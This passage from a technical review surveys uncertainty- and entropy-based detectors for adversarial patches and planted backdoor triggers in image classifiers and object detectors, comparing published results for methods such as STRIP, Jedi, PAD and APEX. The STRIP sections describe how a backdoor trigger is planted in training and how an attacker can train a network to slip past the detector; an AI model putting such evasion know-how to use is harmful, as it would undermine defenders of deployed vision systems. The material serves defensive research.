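Schweighofer and colleagues directly tested what happens when a detector assumes the wrong direction. They separately trained ten networks on each of four datasets of small images, then attacked one network from each group of ten. They used FGSM, which takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels. The researchers kept only the images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

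FGSM raised the attacked network's entropy, and PGD lowered it. Schweighofer and colleagues found that entropy detected PGD worse than guessing when they treated high entropy as the sign of an attack, but better than any other measure they tried when they treated low entropy as the sign. Reversing the direction of a score can turn an AUC of 0.2 into 0.8, for example, without adding any information about the image.

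They warn against relying on this, because the reversed detector works only if someone already knows that the attack makes the network confident.

Averaging the ten networks' outputs partly avoided the problem. Under PGD, the entropy of the average output rose slightly while the attacked network's entropy fell, because the attack fooled the other nine less thoroughly. Measures of disagreement among the networks worked best against PGD when high values counted as suspicious, but against FGSM they did worse than the entropy of the average output. Running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as running one.

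Schweighofer and colleagues left out clean images that the network misclassified. Predictions on such images tend to have high entropy, so a detector in use, which would have to process them, would probably raise more false alarms from high entropy than these tests indicate.

### How the results compare

The studies differ in the attack, the model and the quantity measured, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. The table lists what each design can test.

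| Study | Attack | Result | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maag and Fischer | Patches against two segmentation models | Better detection where the patch mislabelled more pixels | Whether a detector trained on other attacks and other models still works on patches |
| Maag and colleagues | Faint changes, five segmentation models | 89.36% average accuracy at the best threshold | How well average uncertainty reveals attacks other than patches |
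| Braunegg and colleagues | Printed patches, about 2% of the photograph | Fooling events more uncertain than other detections | Whether uncertainty picks out false detections caused by patches made for other models |
| Ma and colleagues | Patches covering half of a tiny image | Few confident errors | Whether large universal patches share the low entropy of image-specific attacks |
| Schweighofer and colleagues | Faint changes in one step or many | Entropy up after one step, down after many | Whether the assumed direction decides the outcome |

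The evidence for low entropy comes mainly from attacks that took many steps and were tailored to a single image and a known model. The patches in the five studies had to work on many images, and the printed ones also had to work when photographed and when used against an unfamiliar object detector. Those conditions tend to leave an attack incomplete, which makes higher uncertainty more likely. None of the studies measured the entropy produced by a small patch optimised for one scene and one known model, which seems the most likely kind to produce a confident error.

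### From an alarm to an outline

Most of these measures can flag an image but can't show which pixels to cover. A classifier's entropy is one number for the whole image. Maag and Fischer's averages discard location, and their full entropy maps don't reliably outline the patch, because entropy is also high along the borders of ordinary objects. A patch can also change labels far away from it, so the most uncertain pixels may lie outside it. The boxes in APRICOT give a rough position, but a detection needed an IoU of only 0.10 with the patch to count as a fooling event.

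Uncertainty can be used to outline a patch, but the known example uses a separate network. *Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)* (Chua, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains a segmentation model to mark patch pixels. The model's weights vary randomly, so repeated runs give a range of probabilities that each pixel belongs to the patch. DUET clears a pixel only if the upper end of that range is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a range from 0.1 to 0.4 would clear the pixel and a range from 0.2 to 0.6 would flag it. DUET measures uncertainty about where the patch is and does not use the attacked model's output.

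Other patch finders don't use uncertainty. *Segment and Complete* (2021) uses a network trained to outline patches, and its defence cut the attack success rate on the APRICOT photographs from 7.97% to 2.17%. Braunegg and colleagues trained an object detector to find patches, and it reached an average precision of 0.943 on their photographs at an IoU threshold of 0.5. When they trained it on squares and circles of random noise instead of adversarial patches, it still reached 0.936. The patches in that collection apparently stood out by their shape and colour, and Braunegg and colleagues expect that an attacker could evade such a detector by making the patch look more like its surroundings.

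## Experiments that cover or blend parts of the image

A defender can learn more from changing the image and running the classifier again than from a single prediction. If a patch determines the label, covering the patch should change the output, while covering an equal area elsewhere should not. *PatchGuard++* (2021) uses this difference to defend against patches. It hides part of a network's internal features, which generally changes the label of a patched image but not of a clean one. Other methods blend the image with unrelated pictures to check whether something in the original image keeps producing the same label.

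### Covering one position at a time

Li and colleagues call their measure Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy. Their detector works in five steps:

1. Cover the top-left corner of the image with a dark square block.
2. Run the classifier on the covered image and compute the prediction entropy.
3. Move the block and repeat, from left to right and top to bottom, until it has crossed the whole image.
4. Average the entropies.
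5. Report an attack if the average is above a threshold, by default 0.1.

With $n$ block positions and $K$ classes, the score is

$$H_{\text{SMCE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\right),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ with the block at position $i$. The highest possible score for ten classes is 3.32 bits. The default threshold is strict. A prediction with 98.7% on one label and the rest on another already has an entropy of 0.1 bits.

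Li and colleagues plot each prediction entropy at the position of its block to make an entropy map, with high values in red or black and low values in yellow or white. Their maps for images attacked with FGSM, the one-step whole-image attack, are visibly darker than those for clean images.

Like the expected entropy of several model versions, the score averages the entropies of separate predictions and ignores how the predictions differ. It therefore does not quite measure how much the confidence and the label fluctuate as the block moves, which is how Li and colleagues describe it. An ambiguous clean photograph can score high even if its prediction stays the same, while an output that jumps between two confident labels scores low.

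### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Li and colleagues compared 1,800 clean test images with 200 attacked images from each of nine attacks: JSMA, PGD, DeepFool, FGSM, BIM, FFGSM, APGD, Pixle and PIFGSMPP. Attacked images scored clearly higher than clean ones for most attacks, but the two distributions overlapped heavily for BIM, PGD, APGD and PIFGSMPP.

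In the detection tests they added a tenth attack, OnePixel. They report accuracy above 62% in most cases and up to 96.5%. The highest accuracy was for JSMA with a 3-by-3 block, but a 7-by-7 block worked best against most attacks. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only if half the test images carried an attack. The false positive rates in the table follow from these figures.

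| Attack (7-by-7 block, ResNet-18) | Accuracy | True positive rate | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 96.0% | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 90.0% | 95% | 15% |
| Pixle | 89.0% | 96% | 18% |
| FGSM | 85.5% | 93% | 22% |
| FFGSM | 82.0% | 86% | 22% |
| PIFGSMPP | 79.0% | 83% | 25% |
| PGD | 76.0% | 75% | 23% |
| APGD | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |
| OnePixel | 73.5% | 77% | 30% |
| BIM | 62.5% | 81% | 56% |

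An accuracy of 62.5% is weak, since guessing would be right half the time. The detector caught 81% of the BIM images only by also flagging more than half of the clean ones. The accuracies are also overstated because each comes from the best of several thresholds, as in Maag and Fischer's tests. With the threshold fixed at 0.1, accuracy stayed above 75% for every attack except BIM and OnePixel.

Detection also depends on the classifier. The results in the table come from a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy. With a ResNet-18 that was 80.8% accurate, detection of PGD fell from 76% to 62%. Li and colleagues explain that a weaker classifier makes less confident predictions on clean images, which raises their entropy and brings it closer to that of attacked images. With a ResNet-50 that was 79.1% accurate, detection of BIM was 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

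Li and colleagues also compare their 76% accuracy against PGD attacks with about 47% for adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, but the two figures measure different things. The 76% is the accuracy of a yes-or-no decision, where guessing scores 50%, while the 47% is the share of attacked images that the retrained classifier labels correctly, where guessing among ten labels would score 10%.

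The ranking of the attacks fits the earlier findings about entropy in a single prediction. BIM is another name for I-FGSM, the many-step attack that also evaded Maag and Fischer's detectors because it made the model confident. DeepFool stops just past a decision boundary, and in *Pixle*, Ponponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022) stopped the Pixle attack as soon as the label was wrong. Both attacks leave the prediction uncertain even before any part of the image is covered.

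Much of the signal may therefore come from the original prediction rather than from covering parts of the image. Covering with a 3-by-3 block, which hides less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, detected DeepFool with 91.5% accuracy, slightly better than with larger blocks. Li and colleagues did not compare their score with the prediction entropy of the uncovered image. That comparison would show how much the hundreds of extra predictions add.

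### None of the nine attacks is a patch

FGSM, FFGSM, BIM, PGD, APGD and DeepFool make small changes throughout the image. JSMA alters individual pixels that strongly influence the output. Two of the other attacks are not patch attacks, although their names might suggest it.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed PIFGSMPP in *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks*. The method is called "patch-wise" because its noise is similar across neighbouring pixels, but the noise covers the whole image, and no pixel may change by more than ε. Pixle copies pixels from a small area to other positions, which were random in the main tests. On CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, it changed about 27 scattered pixels on average, or 2.6% of the image. OnePixel, the extra attack, also changes only a few separate pixels.

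The accuracy of 62% to 96.5% therefore does not directly measure performance on adversarial patches. Covering part of the image also affects patches and whole-image perturbations differently. Each block removes a little of a whole-image perturbation but never all of it. A patch is in one place, so most blocks miss it and a few may cover it completely. Its entropy map should be uneven, and averaging the map may hide the few positions where a block covers the patch.

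Block size would also be a problem on images this small. The smallest patches that Ma and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 covered 10% of the image, or about 102 pixels. A 7-by-7 block has 49 pixels, so it could hide less than half of such a patch. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) treats this as a separate case, in which no position of the block removes the patch and every prediction may be wrong.

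### Blending to find planted triggers

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used blending to look for triggers that an attacker had planted during training. In a backdoor or trojan attack, as this is often called, the attacker adds a pattern to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network behaves normally on clean images but gives the target label when the pattern appears. Someone who makes an adversarial patch instead attacks a network that was trained normally.

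In their introductory example, Gao and colleagues added a small square to the corner of 600 handwritten training digits and relabelled them all "7". The trained network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and classified 99.86% of digits with the square as "7".

To test an incoming image, STRIP makes $N$ copies and blends each with a different clean picture, like a double exposure. It runs the classifier on every blend and averages the entropies:

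$$H_{\text{STRIP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n),$$

where $p_n$ is the list of class probabilities for blend $n$. When Gao and colleagues blended a clean "8" with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the network gave varying answers. When the "8" had the square in its corner, the answer was "7" every time. STRIP therefore raises an alarm when the average entropy is unusually low.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. On CIFAR-10 with one small trigger, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. If these values follow a normal distribution, 1% of clean images fall below a threshold set 2.33 standard deviations under the mean, at about 0.27 bits. Gao and colleagues used 0.28.

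With $N = 100$, entropy completely separated the clean CIFAR-10 images from those with the trigger. The lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 bits, and the highest among 2,000 images with the trigger was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit. On the handwritten digits, a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images missed 1.85% of the images with the square.

The digits may have been harder because STRIP, like Li and colleagues' score, does not detect disagreement between confident predictions. The mean entropy for clean digits was 0.196 bits, far below the 0.97 bits for CIFAR-10.

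### Why the two methods look for opposite signs

Li and colleagues treat high entropy as the sign of an attack, while Gao and colleagues treat low entropy as the sign. The two methods change the image by different amounts, so clean images have different baseline entropy under each. The methods also face attacks of different strength.

| Change to the image | Clean image | Attacked image | Sign of an attack |
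|---|---|---|---|
| Small covering block | Most of the object stays visible, so entropy is low | The block disturbs a fragile attack, so entropy rises | High entropy |
| Blend with another picture | Two pictures compete, so entropy is high | The trigger still determines the label, so entropy stays low | Low entropy |

An attacker optimises a universal patch to work on many backgrounds, so it might survive blending as a planted trigger does. But blending fades the patch. If both pictures have equal weight, a white patch pixel over a black pixel becomes mid-grey, and a patch trained at full contrast may not work at half contrast. Gao and colleagues tested only planted triggers, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

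Blending also cannot locate a patch, because it alters every pixel at once and produces one score for the whole image, whereas a covering block produces a score for each position.

### Triggers that STRIP misses

In *MISA*, Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) tested STRIP on a much wider range of triggers. They trained 376 networks with triggers that always appeared in the same form and place, and 33 with triggers that varied in pattern and location. STRIP's false positive rate averaged between 0% and 3%, but its detection rate varied greatly.

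| Dataset | Images with a fixed trigger that STRIP detected | Images with a varying trigger that STRIP detected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 49.8% | 89.9% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 71.9% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 96.6% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 26.2% | 16.5% |

Gao and colleagues had reported no errors on the traffic signs, but they tested only one trigger. STRIP's results across Kiourti and colleagues' networks with fixed triggers had a standard deviation of 37.4 percentage points, so it found some triggers reliably and hardly ever found others.

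The entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped substantially when the triggers were near the main part of the image, were spread over the whole image, were Instagram filters, or varied. Some triggers placed over the main object even gave higher entropy than clean images, the reverse of the pattern STRIP relies on. Kiourti and colleagues show how this can happen with a triggered traffic sign. When they blended it with a picture that was white where the trigger was, the trigger faded and the network labelled the blend as the other picture.

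Kiourti and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, which found more of the triggers than STRIP did but flagged about 15% of clean images. They used STRIP's suggested threshold for the main comparison, but their curves for the digits and traffic signs show that no other threshold would have separated clean images from those with triggers well.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. A trigger may work only on certain classes, for example by making the network label animals as horses while having no effect on ships. The entropies it produces differ from those of clean images, but a defender who has only clean images cannot set a suitable threshold. An attacker can also train the network to give random labels to blends that contain the trigger. In their test, this made the entropies of clean and triggered images similar, and the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. It also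 raised the entropy of clean images above 3 bits, close to the maximum for ten classes, which would alert a defender who checked. The maker of a patch does not control training, so they could not use this method.

Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, found that STRIP's entropies for triggered and clean images overlap substantially when a planted trigger works only some of the time. Adversarial patches are often unreliable too, as Kimhi and colleagues found when they placed them at random.

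### An entropy map for a confident patch

An example with made-up numbers shows what a covering block could reveal about a small patch that makes the classifier very confident. The premise is realistic, since Kimhi and colleagues report that small patches cause confident errors. At the worst position, one 50-by-50 patch lowered the probability of the correct label by 62 percentage points on average.

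Suppose a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a banana contains a 50-by-50 toaster patch whose top-left corner is 88 pixels from the left and top edges. A 64-by-64 block moves across the photograph in steps of 8 pixels, so it has 21 possible positions in each direction, or 441 in total. Suppose also that the patch keeps its full effect until the block hides a quarter of it, and loses its effect once the block hides three quarters.

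| Share of the patch that the block hides | Output | Entropy | Number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a quarter, or none | 99% "toaster", 1% "banana" | 0.08 bits | 343 |
| Between a quarter and three quarters | 50% "toaster", 50% "banana" | 1.00 bit | 77 |
| Three quarters or more | 1% "toaster", 99% "banana" | 0.08 bits | 21 |

In the entropy map, the 77 uncertain positions form a ring. The 21 positions where the block hides most or all of the patch are inside the ring, and the 343 where the patch still works are outside it. Entropy is equally low in both regions because the classifier predicts "banana" inside the ring and "toaster" outside it with equal confidence.

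A defender who looked only for the highest entropy would place the block on the ring, leaving between a quarter and three quarters of the patch visible. Choosing the lowest entropy would be no better, since most low values come from blocks that miss the patch.

The label change resolves this, because only the 21 positions inside the ring give "banana". The average centre of the blocks at those positions is 112 pixels from the left and 112 from the top, and the true centre of the patch is at 113 and 113. Minority Reports, a defence by McCoyd, Park and colleagues that relies on such clusters of labels, produced a similar pattern on handwritten digits.

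The average entropy over all positions would be 0.24 bits, compared with 0.08 bits if every block left a clean photograph at 99% "banana". Li and colleagues' default threshold of 0.1 bits would catch the patch, but it would also flag any clean photograph whose top label averaged 98% across the blocks. Such photographs are likely to be common with 1,000 classes.

### How wide the ring is

The width of the ring depends on how suddenly a patch stops working as the block covers more of it. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this for planted triggers. They divided each image into 256 tiles, masked them one by one in random order, and recorded the embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to summarise an image. The embedding changed gradually for clean images, but for images with a trigger it hardly changed until the masking had affected almost half of the trigger, then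 jumped as it came to reflect the ordinary content.

If an adversarial patch behaved like that, the ring of uncertain positions would be thin. If the output is uncertain only while the block hides between 45% and 55% of the toaster patch, the number of uncertain positions falls from 77 to 19, and the average entropy falls from 0.24 to 0.12 bits, close to the value for the clean photograph. But the number of positions that give "banana" rises from 21 to 39. A sudden switch therefore makes the patch harder to detect from entropy but easier to detect from changes in the label.

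Huang and colleagues' detector groups the embeddings by similarity and raises an alarm if they form more than one group. It therefore detects the jump directly, without using entropy. This experiment doesn't show whether test-time patches fail as suddenly as planted triggers, since the network never learned to respond to those patches.

Real maps would also be less tidy than the example because a 64-by-64 block hides 8% of the photograph. If the patch is on the banana, the block may hide so much of the fruit that the correct label does not return with high confidence. The centre of the ring would then also have high entropy. This case matters because Kimhi and colleagues found that the most damaging positions for a patch are mostly on the object.

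On a clean photograph, a block over the object's most distinctive part, such as a dog's face, can also raise the entropy or change the label. The resulting map could have a small cluster of different labels much like the one a patch produces, except that the majority label is correct.

A block smaller than the patch may never reach the centre of the ring. In the example, a 40-by-40 block can hide at most 64% of the patch. Under the original assumption of a gradual change, every position of the block would then give either a confident "toaster" or an even split, and "banana" would never be the top prediction.

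### The number of forward passes

Each block position requires a forward pass, which is one complete run of the classifier. For a square image with side $W$, a block with side $b$ and a step of $s$ pixels, called the stride, the number of passes is

$$n = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{W-b}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2 ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Image | Block | Stride | Forward passes |
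|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 7 by 7 | 1 | 676 |
| 224 by 224 | 64 by 64 | 16 | 121 |
| 224 by 224 | 64 by 64 | 8 | 441 |
| 224 by 224 | 64 by 64 | 1 | 25,921 |

A larger stride saves computation but makes the map coarser. A 64-by-64 block is 14 pixels wider than a 50-by-50 patch, so with a stride of 15 or less, at least one block covers the whole patch, provided the last block reaches the edge of the image. With a stride of 16, a one-pixel strip of the patch can remain visible. A defender who doesn't know the size of the patch has to repeat the sweep with several block sizes.

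The time grows more slowly than the number of passes, because a graphics processor can classify many images together. Gao and colleagues measured this for STRIP with a small network and 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs. One ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds, and a batch of ten blends took 6.025 milliseconds. Ten blends were enough to separate clean and triggered images in that test.

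Using covering blocks on full-sized photographs requires far more computation. A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32-by-32 one, and processing ten camera frames per second at a stride of 8 would require 4,410 passes per second. Running the blocks only on images whose first prediction is uncertain could save most of that work, but it would skip every image in which the patch makes the classifier confident, where a change of label under a covering block would be the most useful evidence.

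## Experiments that locate patches by the entropy of the pixels

Some defences, including Jedi, examine only the pixels, so they avoid the repeated classifier runs that covering blocks requires. Before passing the image to the model, they measure image entropy or a related statistic in each part and cover or repaint the parts that look too disordered to be natural.

### Why patches tend to have high image entropy

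Natural photographs are fairly predictable. Someone who sees part of a lawn can guess what the next part looks like. A universal patch has to change a model's prediction in many different scenes from within a small area, so Tarchoun and colleagues expected it to contain more information than an ordinary piece of a photograph.

To check this, they cut random 50-by-50-pixel crops from two image collections and slid a window of the same size over a set of patches, some their own and some from other papers. Mean entropy was about 30% higher in the patches than in the crops. But entropy varied widely among the natural crops, so the two distributions overlapped slightly.

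Even a slight overlap can cause many false alarms. Suppose natural crops average 5.0 bits with a standard deviation of 1.0, and patches average 6.5 bits. If the natural values follow a normal distribution, about 7% of them exceed the patch average. A 224-by-224 photograph holds sixteen such crops side by side, so a clean photograph would contain, on average, about one crop with entropy above the patch average.

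Tarchoun and colleagues also tracked entropy while they optimised a patch with Brown and colleagues' method. The patch began as a uniform square, with zero entropy. Its entropy quickly passed the average for natural crops and rose well above it, close to that of random noise. The size of the rise is more informative than the rise itself, because almost any change to a uniform square raises its entropy.

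High entropy alone doesn't make a pattern adversarial. Bayer (2025) placed 100 patches of random noise and 100 plain grey ones on the people in a photograph and ran the object detector YOLOv7. Both kinds had little effect, although noise has nearly the highest possible entropy and plain grey has none. A patch detector based on image entropy would flag the harmless noise as readily as a real attack.

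### How Jedi finds and repaints a patch

Jedi first makes an entropy map of the pixels with a sliding window, then keeps only the positions above a threshold:

$$\text{thr} = \mu_{\text{clean}} + (w_{\text{tolerance}} + w_{\text{image}})\,\sigma_{\text{clean}} .$$

Here $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in known clean images from the same source. The defender sets $w_{\text{tolerance}}$ according to how many false alarms they can accept, and $w_{\text{image}}$ adjusts the threshold to the entropies in the current image. Tarchoun and colleagues had tried fixed thresholds and concluded that a value that works for one outdoor scene may not work for another.

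With the made-up figures above, a tolerance weight of 0.5 and an image weight of 0.3 give a threshold of 5.8 bits. If a cluttered street raises the image weight to 1.0, the threshold rises to 6.5 bits. A region with 6.2 bits would count as suspicious in the first image but not in the second. The adjustment reduces false alarms in cluttered scenes but makes patches there easier to miss.

The regions that remain may cover only part of the patch, and some may not belong to it. In natural images, high entropy occurs mostly along edges, so it tends to form scattered specks. Jedi removes these specks and passes the rest to an autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct complete data from incomplete data. This autoencoder has a single hidden layer of 100 units. It takes the map of high-entropy regions and outputs a mask with the full outline of the patch.

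Tarchoun and colleagues trained the autoencoder on masks that showed the most likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches. The network can therefore turn a few fragments into a neat square, but its training helps less when a patch has an unusual shape.

Finally, Jedi inpaints the mask, working inward from the edge and replacing each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels from outside the mask. The filled area only has to look ordinary enough for the model to recognise the rest of the scene, even if it doesn't match what was behind the patch.

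### Jedi's results and the 94% figure

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, Jedi located 87.20% of patches on ImageNet, 90.71% on Pascal VOC 2007 (everyday photographs) and 93.49% on CASIA (people walking indoors). Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), an earlier defence that smooths areas where pixel values change abruptly, located between 34% and 57% on the same datasets.

On INRIA, a set of outdoor photographs of pedestrians, Jedi located 38.80% of patches, compared with 73.11% for LGS. That test differed from the others in its patches, which were naturalistic, as well as in its backgrounds. Tarchoun and colleagues say that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average, which matches the mean of the other three results. With INRIA included, the mean is 78%.

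The next table shows how well the models performed before the attack, under attack, and with Jedi in place. The figures are accuracy for the two classification datasets and average precision for the two person-detection datasets. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the lost performance that Jedi restored.

| Dataset | Before attack | Under attack | With Jedi | Share of loss restored |
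|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.10% | 39.26% | 64.34% | 72% |
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 72.17% | 26.94% | 66.40% | 87% |
| CASIA | 91.47% | 39.60% | 88.21% | 94% |
| INRIA | 53.22% | 12.17% | 28.03% | 39% |

The paper's main claim is that Jedi recovers "up to 94%" of successful attacks, which is the top of a range from 67.0% to 94.4%. The lowest rate, 66.95%, was on ImageNet. The highest probably comes from CASIA, where the controlled indoor setting makes a disordered patch easiest to detect. INRIA probably falls below this range, since Jedi restored only 39% of the lost average precision there.

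Tarchoun and colleagues chose INRIA as an example of an uncontrolled outdoor setting with high entropy. In a follow-up, *An information-theoretic perspective of physical adversarial patches*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2024) compared the images on which Jedi and related defences failed. Many of the shared failures were on high-entropy images. A modified version, Adaptive Jedi, improved performance on such images by up to 9%.

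### Jedi in other researchers' tests

Jedi did worse in tests run by other researchers. Zheng and colleagues measured average precision for detecting people across eleven object detectors and many kinds of patch. The average was 30.74% without a defence, 58.85% with Jedi and 71.58% with LGS. Jedi had beaten LGS in most of Tarchoun and colleagues' own comparisons.

The settings may be part of the reason. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Jedi's default parameters worked less well on their images, so they tuned the parameters for some of the patches. They used the INRIA dataset and counted a patch as located if the mask covered at least half of it. Jedi located 9% to 41% of patches, depending on the type. Most of these results are close to the 38.80% in the original paper, so the disagreement is largely about which dataset represents normal use.

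A 75-by-75-pixel noise patch in the corner of the image cut the mean average precision of the object detector Faster R-CNN from 96.13% to 52.52%. Jedi restored the precision to 94.15% even though it located the patch in only 9.38% of cases, so something other than accurate masking must have weakened the attack.

The cause may have been resizing. When Jing and colleagues ran Jedi on the APRICOT photographs of printed patches, it failed to find the patches but still lowered the attack success rate. They attribute this to the autoencoder stage, which resizes the image. If the same thing happened with the noise patch, some of Jedi's benefit does not come from using entropy. Resizing the images without masking them would show how much.

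### Counting edges

Image entropy ignores how the pixels are arranged, so an evening sky or a softly lit wall can look more suspicious than it should. Edge density, the amount of sharp change in an area, avoids this problem because smooth shading has few edges.

Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023), in *Adversarial Patch Detection and Mitigation by Detecting High Entropy Regions*, built a detector that locates patches by their high pixel entropy, reasoning that patches contain many edges and fine details. They report an IoU of over 88% on patched images from subsets of APRICOT and MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. For comparison, a 53-by-53 mask centred on a 50-by-50 patch has an IoU of 89%, so the detected outlines were very close to the patches' true outlines.

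That result may not hold for patches less conspicuous than those in APRICOT, which stand out by shape and colour. Edge density also doesn't help with foliage, gravel or printed text, which have both high entropy and many edges.

### PAD: comparing a region with its surroundings

A leafy background has high entropy everywhere, but neighboring parts of it look alike. PAD (Patch-Agnostic Defense) uses this similarity to tell clutter from a patch. It doesn't need training on patches or statistics from clean images, both of which Jedi requires.

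The first signal is the mutual information between neighbouring windows of the image, which is unrelated to the mutual information of a prediction. For two windows $A$ and $B$,

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B),$$

where $H(A \mid B)$ is the entropy left in $A$ once the matching pixels in $B$ are known. Suppose each window is half black and half white. If every pixel in $A$ equals the one in the same place in $B$, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the two patterns are unrelated, it is zero. PAD averages the values for the windows above, below, left and right. Jing and colleagues expect a patch to share little information with its surroundings, because the attacker made it separately.

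The second signal comes from JPEG compression, which saves space by rounding away fine detail. Saving a JPEG again at its original quality changes it little, because the rounding has already happened. A pasted patch usually has a different compression history from the photograph around it. PAD saves the image again at several quality levels and measures the squared change in each pixel, which can reveal a region that changes more or less than its surroundings.

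PAD gives the two maps equal weight and keeps the top fifth of values in the combined map. This threshold keeps some pixels even in a clean image, so a further step removes isolated specks and fills small gaps. PAD then runs the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines regions of an image, and blacks out every region with more than half its area inside the remaining map. SAM serves the same purpose as Jedi's autoencoder, but it follows contours in the image instead of learned patch shapes.

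On INRIA, a printable patch called OBJ reduced Faster R-CNN's mean average precision to 50.37%. Jedi raised it to 61.40% and PAD to 84.55%. PAD located 85.90% of these patches, while Jedi located 28.89%. An independent comparison by Zheng and colleagues also ranked PAD above Jedi, with an average precision of 76.12% for PAD.

These tests mostly involve patches pasted into digital images, which favours the compression signal. On one object detector, PAD scored 86.3% against the OBJ patch with the compression map alone, 78.6% with mutual information alone, and 87.5% with both. When someone photographs a printed patch, the camera records and compresses the patch and the background together, so they no longer have different compression histories. Jing and colleagues found that mutual information was the more useful signal in such photographs.

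PAD still did well on the APRICOT photographs, where it cut the attack success rate to 2.27%. But on Zheng and colleagues' own photographs of printed patches, several defences with lower digital scores did better than PAD. It found the patches but often mistook people for patches too. Like a patch, a person in front of a wall shares little information with the surroundings and has a clear outline for SAM to find.

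### High or low mutual information

Researchers disagree about whether unusually high or unusually low values indicate a patch. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, measured mutual information between neighbouring pieces of an image and found abnormally high values where there was a patch. Their defence picks out the unusual pieces with a standard outlier-detection method, then simplifies them mathematically to weaken the patch. It runs on a small device's ordinary processor and restored up to 77% of a model's accuracy against Brown and colleagues' patch.

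The conflict may arise because small samples can make mutual information look too high. Two 50-by-50 windows of unrelated random greys share no information, but they provide only 2,500 pairs of values, while 256 grey levels allow 65,536 different pairs. Nearly every pair that appears does so only once, so a grey level in one window seems to narrow down the grey level in the other. Calculating mutual information directly from the counts therefore gives about 4.6 bits instead of zero.

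This error is largest where pixel values vary most and image entropy is therefore high, so a measurement of mutual information can turn into a measurement of entropy. *PAD* states that a patch should have low mutual information, but its equations use mutual information as the heat value and keep the highest values. Unless the program inverts the map first, PAD may be detecting high entropy instead of low mutual information.

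### APEX: searching smaller areas

A small patch in a large photograph has little effect on statistics calculated for the whole image. Wang, Ni and colleagues call this signal dilution in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, and they designed their 2026 defence, APEX, to avoid it. APEX first runs an object detector and collects every box that the detector labels as a person with at least 10% confidence. Attacks that hide people usually push confidence below the normal cut-off of around 50%, but seldom below 10%. APEX then analyses each box separately, because a patch fills a larger share of a box than of the whole photograph.

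Unlike Jedi and PAD, APEX uses a model in this first step. If the object detector's confidence in a person is below 10%, APEX doesn't search that part of the image. At this threshold, the boxes included 97% of the people in INRIA but only 81% of those in MS COCO.

Within each box, APEX blurs the image to suppress natural fine texture and computes the mutual information $E$ between neighbouring areas. It also measures local entropy in 9-by-9-pixel windows of the unblurred image and rescales it to a value $\tilde{H}$ between 0 and 1. The two combine as

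$$\text{heat} = E\,(1 + 0.5\,\tilde{H}),$$

so high entropy can raise a score by up to half. Wang and colleagues added the entropy term because mutual information is also low in flat areas. A window of plain sky has no entropy, so it can't share any information with its neighbours.

A second map shows abrupt changes in the strength and direction of edges, measured at three scales. It is meant to detect patches whose colours or textures match the background but whose outlines do not. APEX averages the two maps, keeps the top 15% of values, and uses SAM to find the outlines. It then enlarges the masked area slightly to include the patch's border, and a separate inpainting network fills the area.

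The table gives the share of patches each defence located with an IoU above 0.5 in Wang and colleagues' tests. AdvPatch is a standard printed patch for hiding people from object detectors, and T-SEA is a patch designed to work on detectors it was not trained against. TC-EGA is a repeating texture for clothing. The last two rows are attacks on infrared cameras.

| Patch | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
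| AdvPatch | 48.18% | 68.94% | 82.42% |
| T-SEA | 39.54% | 60.39% | 78.63% |
| TC-EGA | 37.99% | 65.37% | 74.55% |
| Infrared, small bulbs | 27.44% | 50.56% | 70.65% |
| Infrared, QR-code pattern | 19.28% | 45.37% | 66.38% |

APEX also located more patches than the other defences in three cases chosen to be difficult: patches smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, flower-shaped patches, and patches on backgrounds with high entropy and many edges. Jedi is weak in the last two cases because it relies on learned shapes and on patches having higher entropy than the scene around them.

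Wang and colleagues removed each part in turn to measure its contribution. Against AdvPatch, removing the blurred map lowered the share of patches located from 82.42% to 61.90%. Removing the edge map raised that share to 93.72%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 5.63% to 23.97%. The edge map therefore works mainly as a filter that rejects suspicious textures without a suspicious outline, but it also rejects some real patches.

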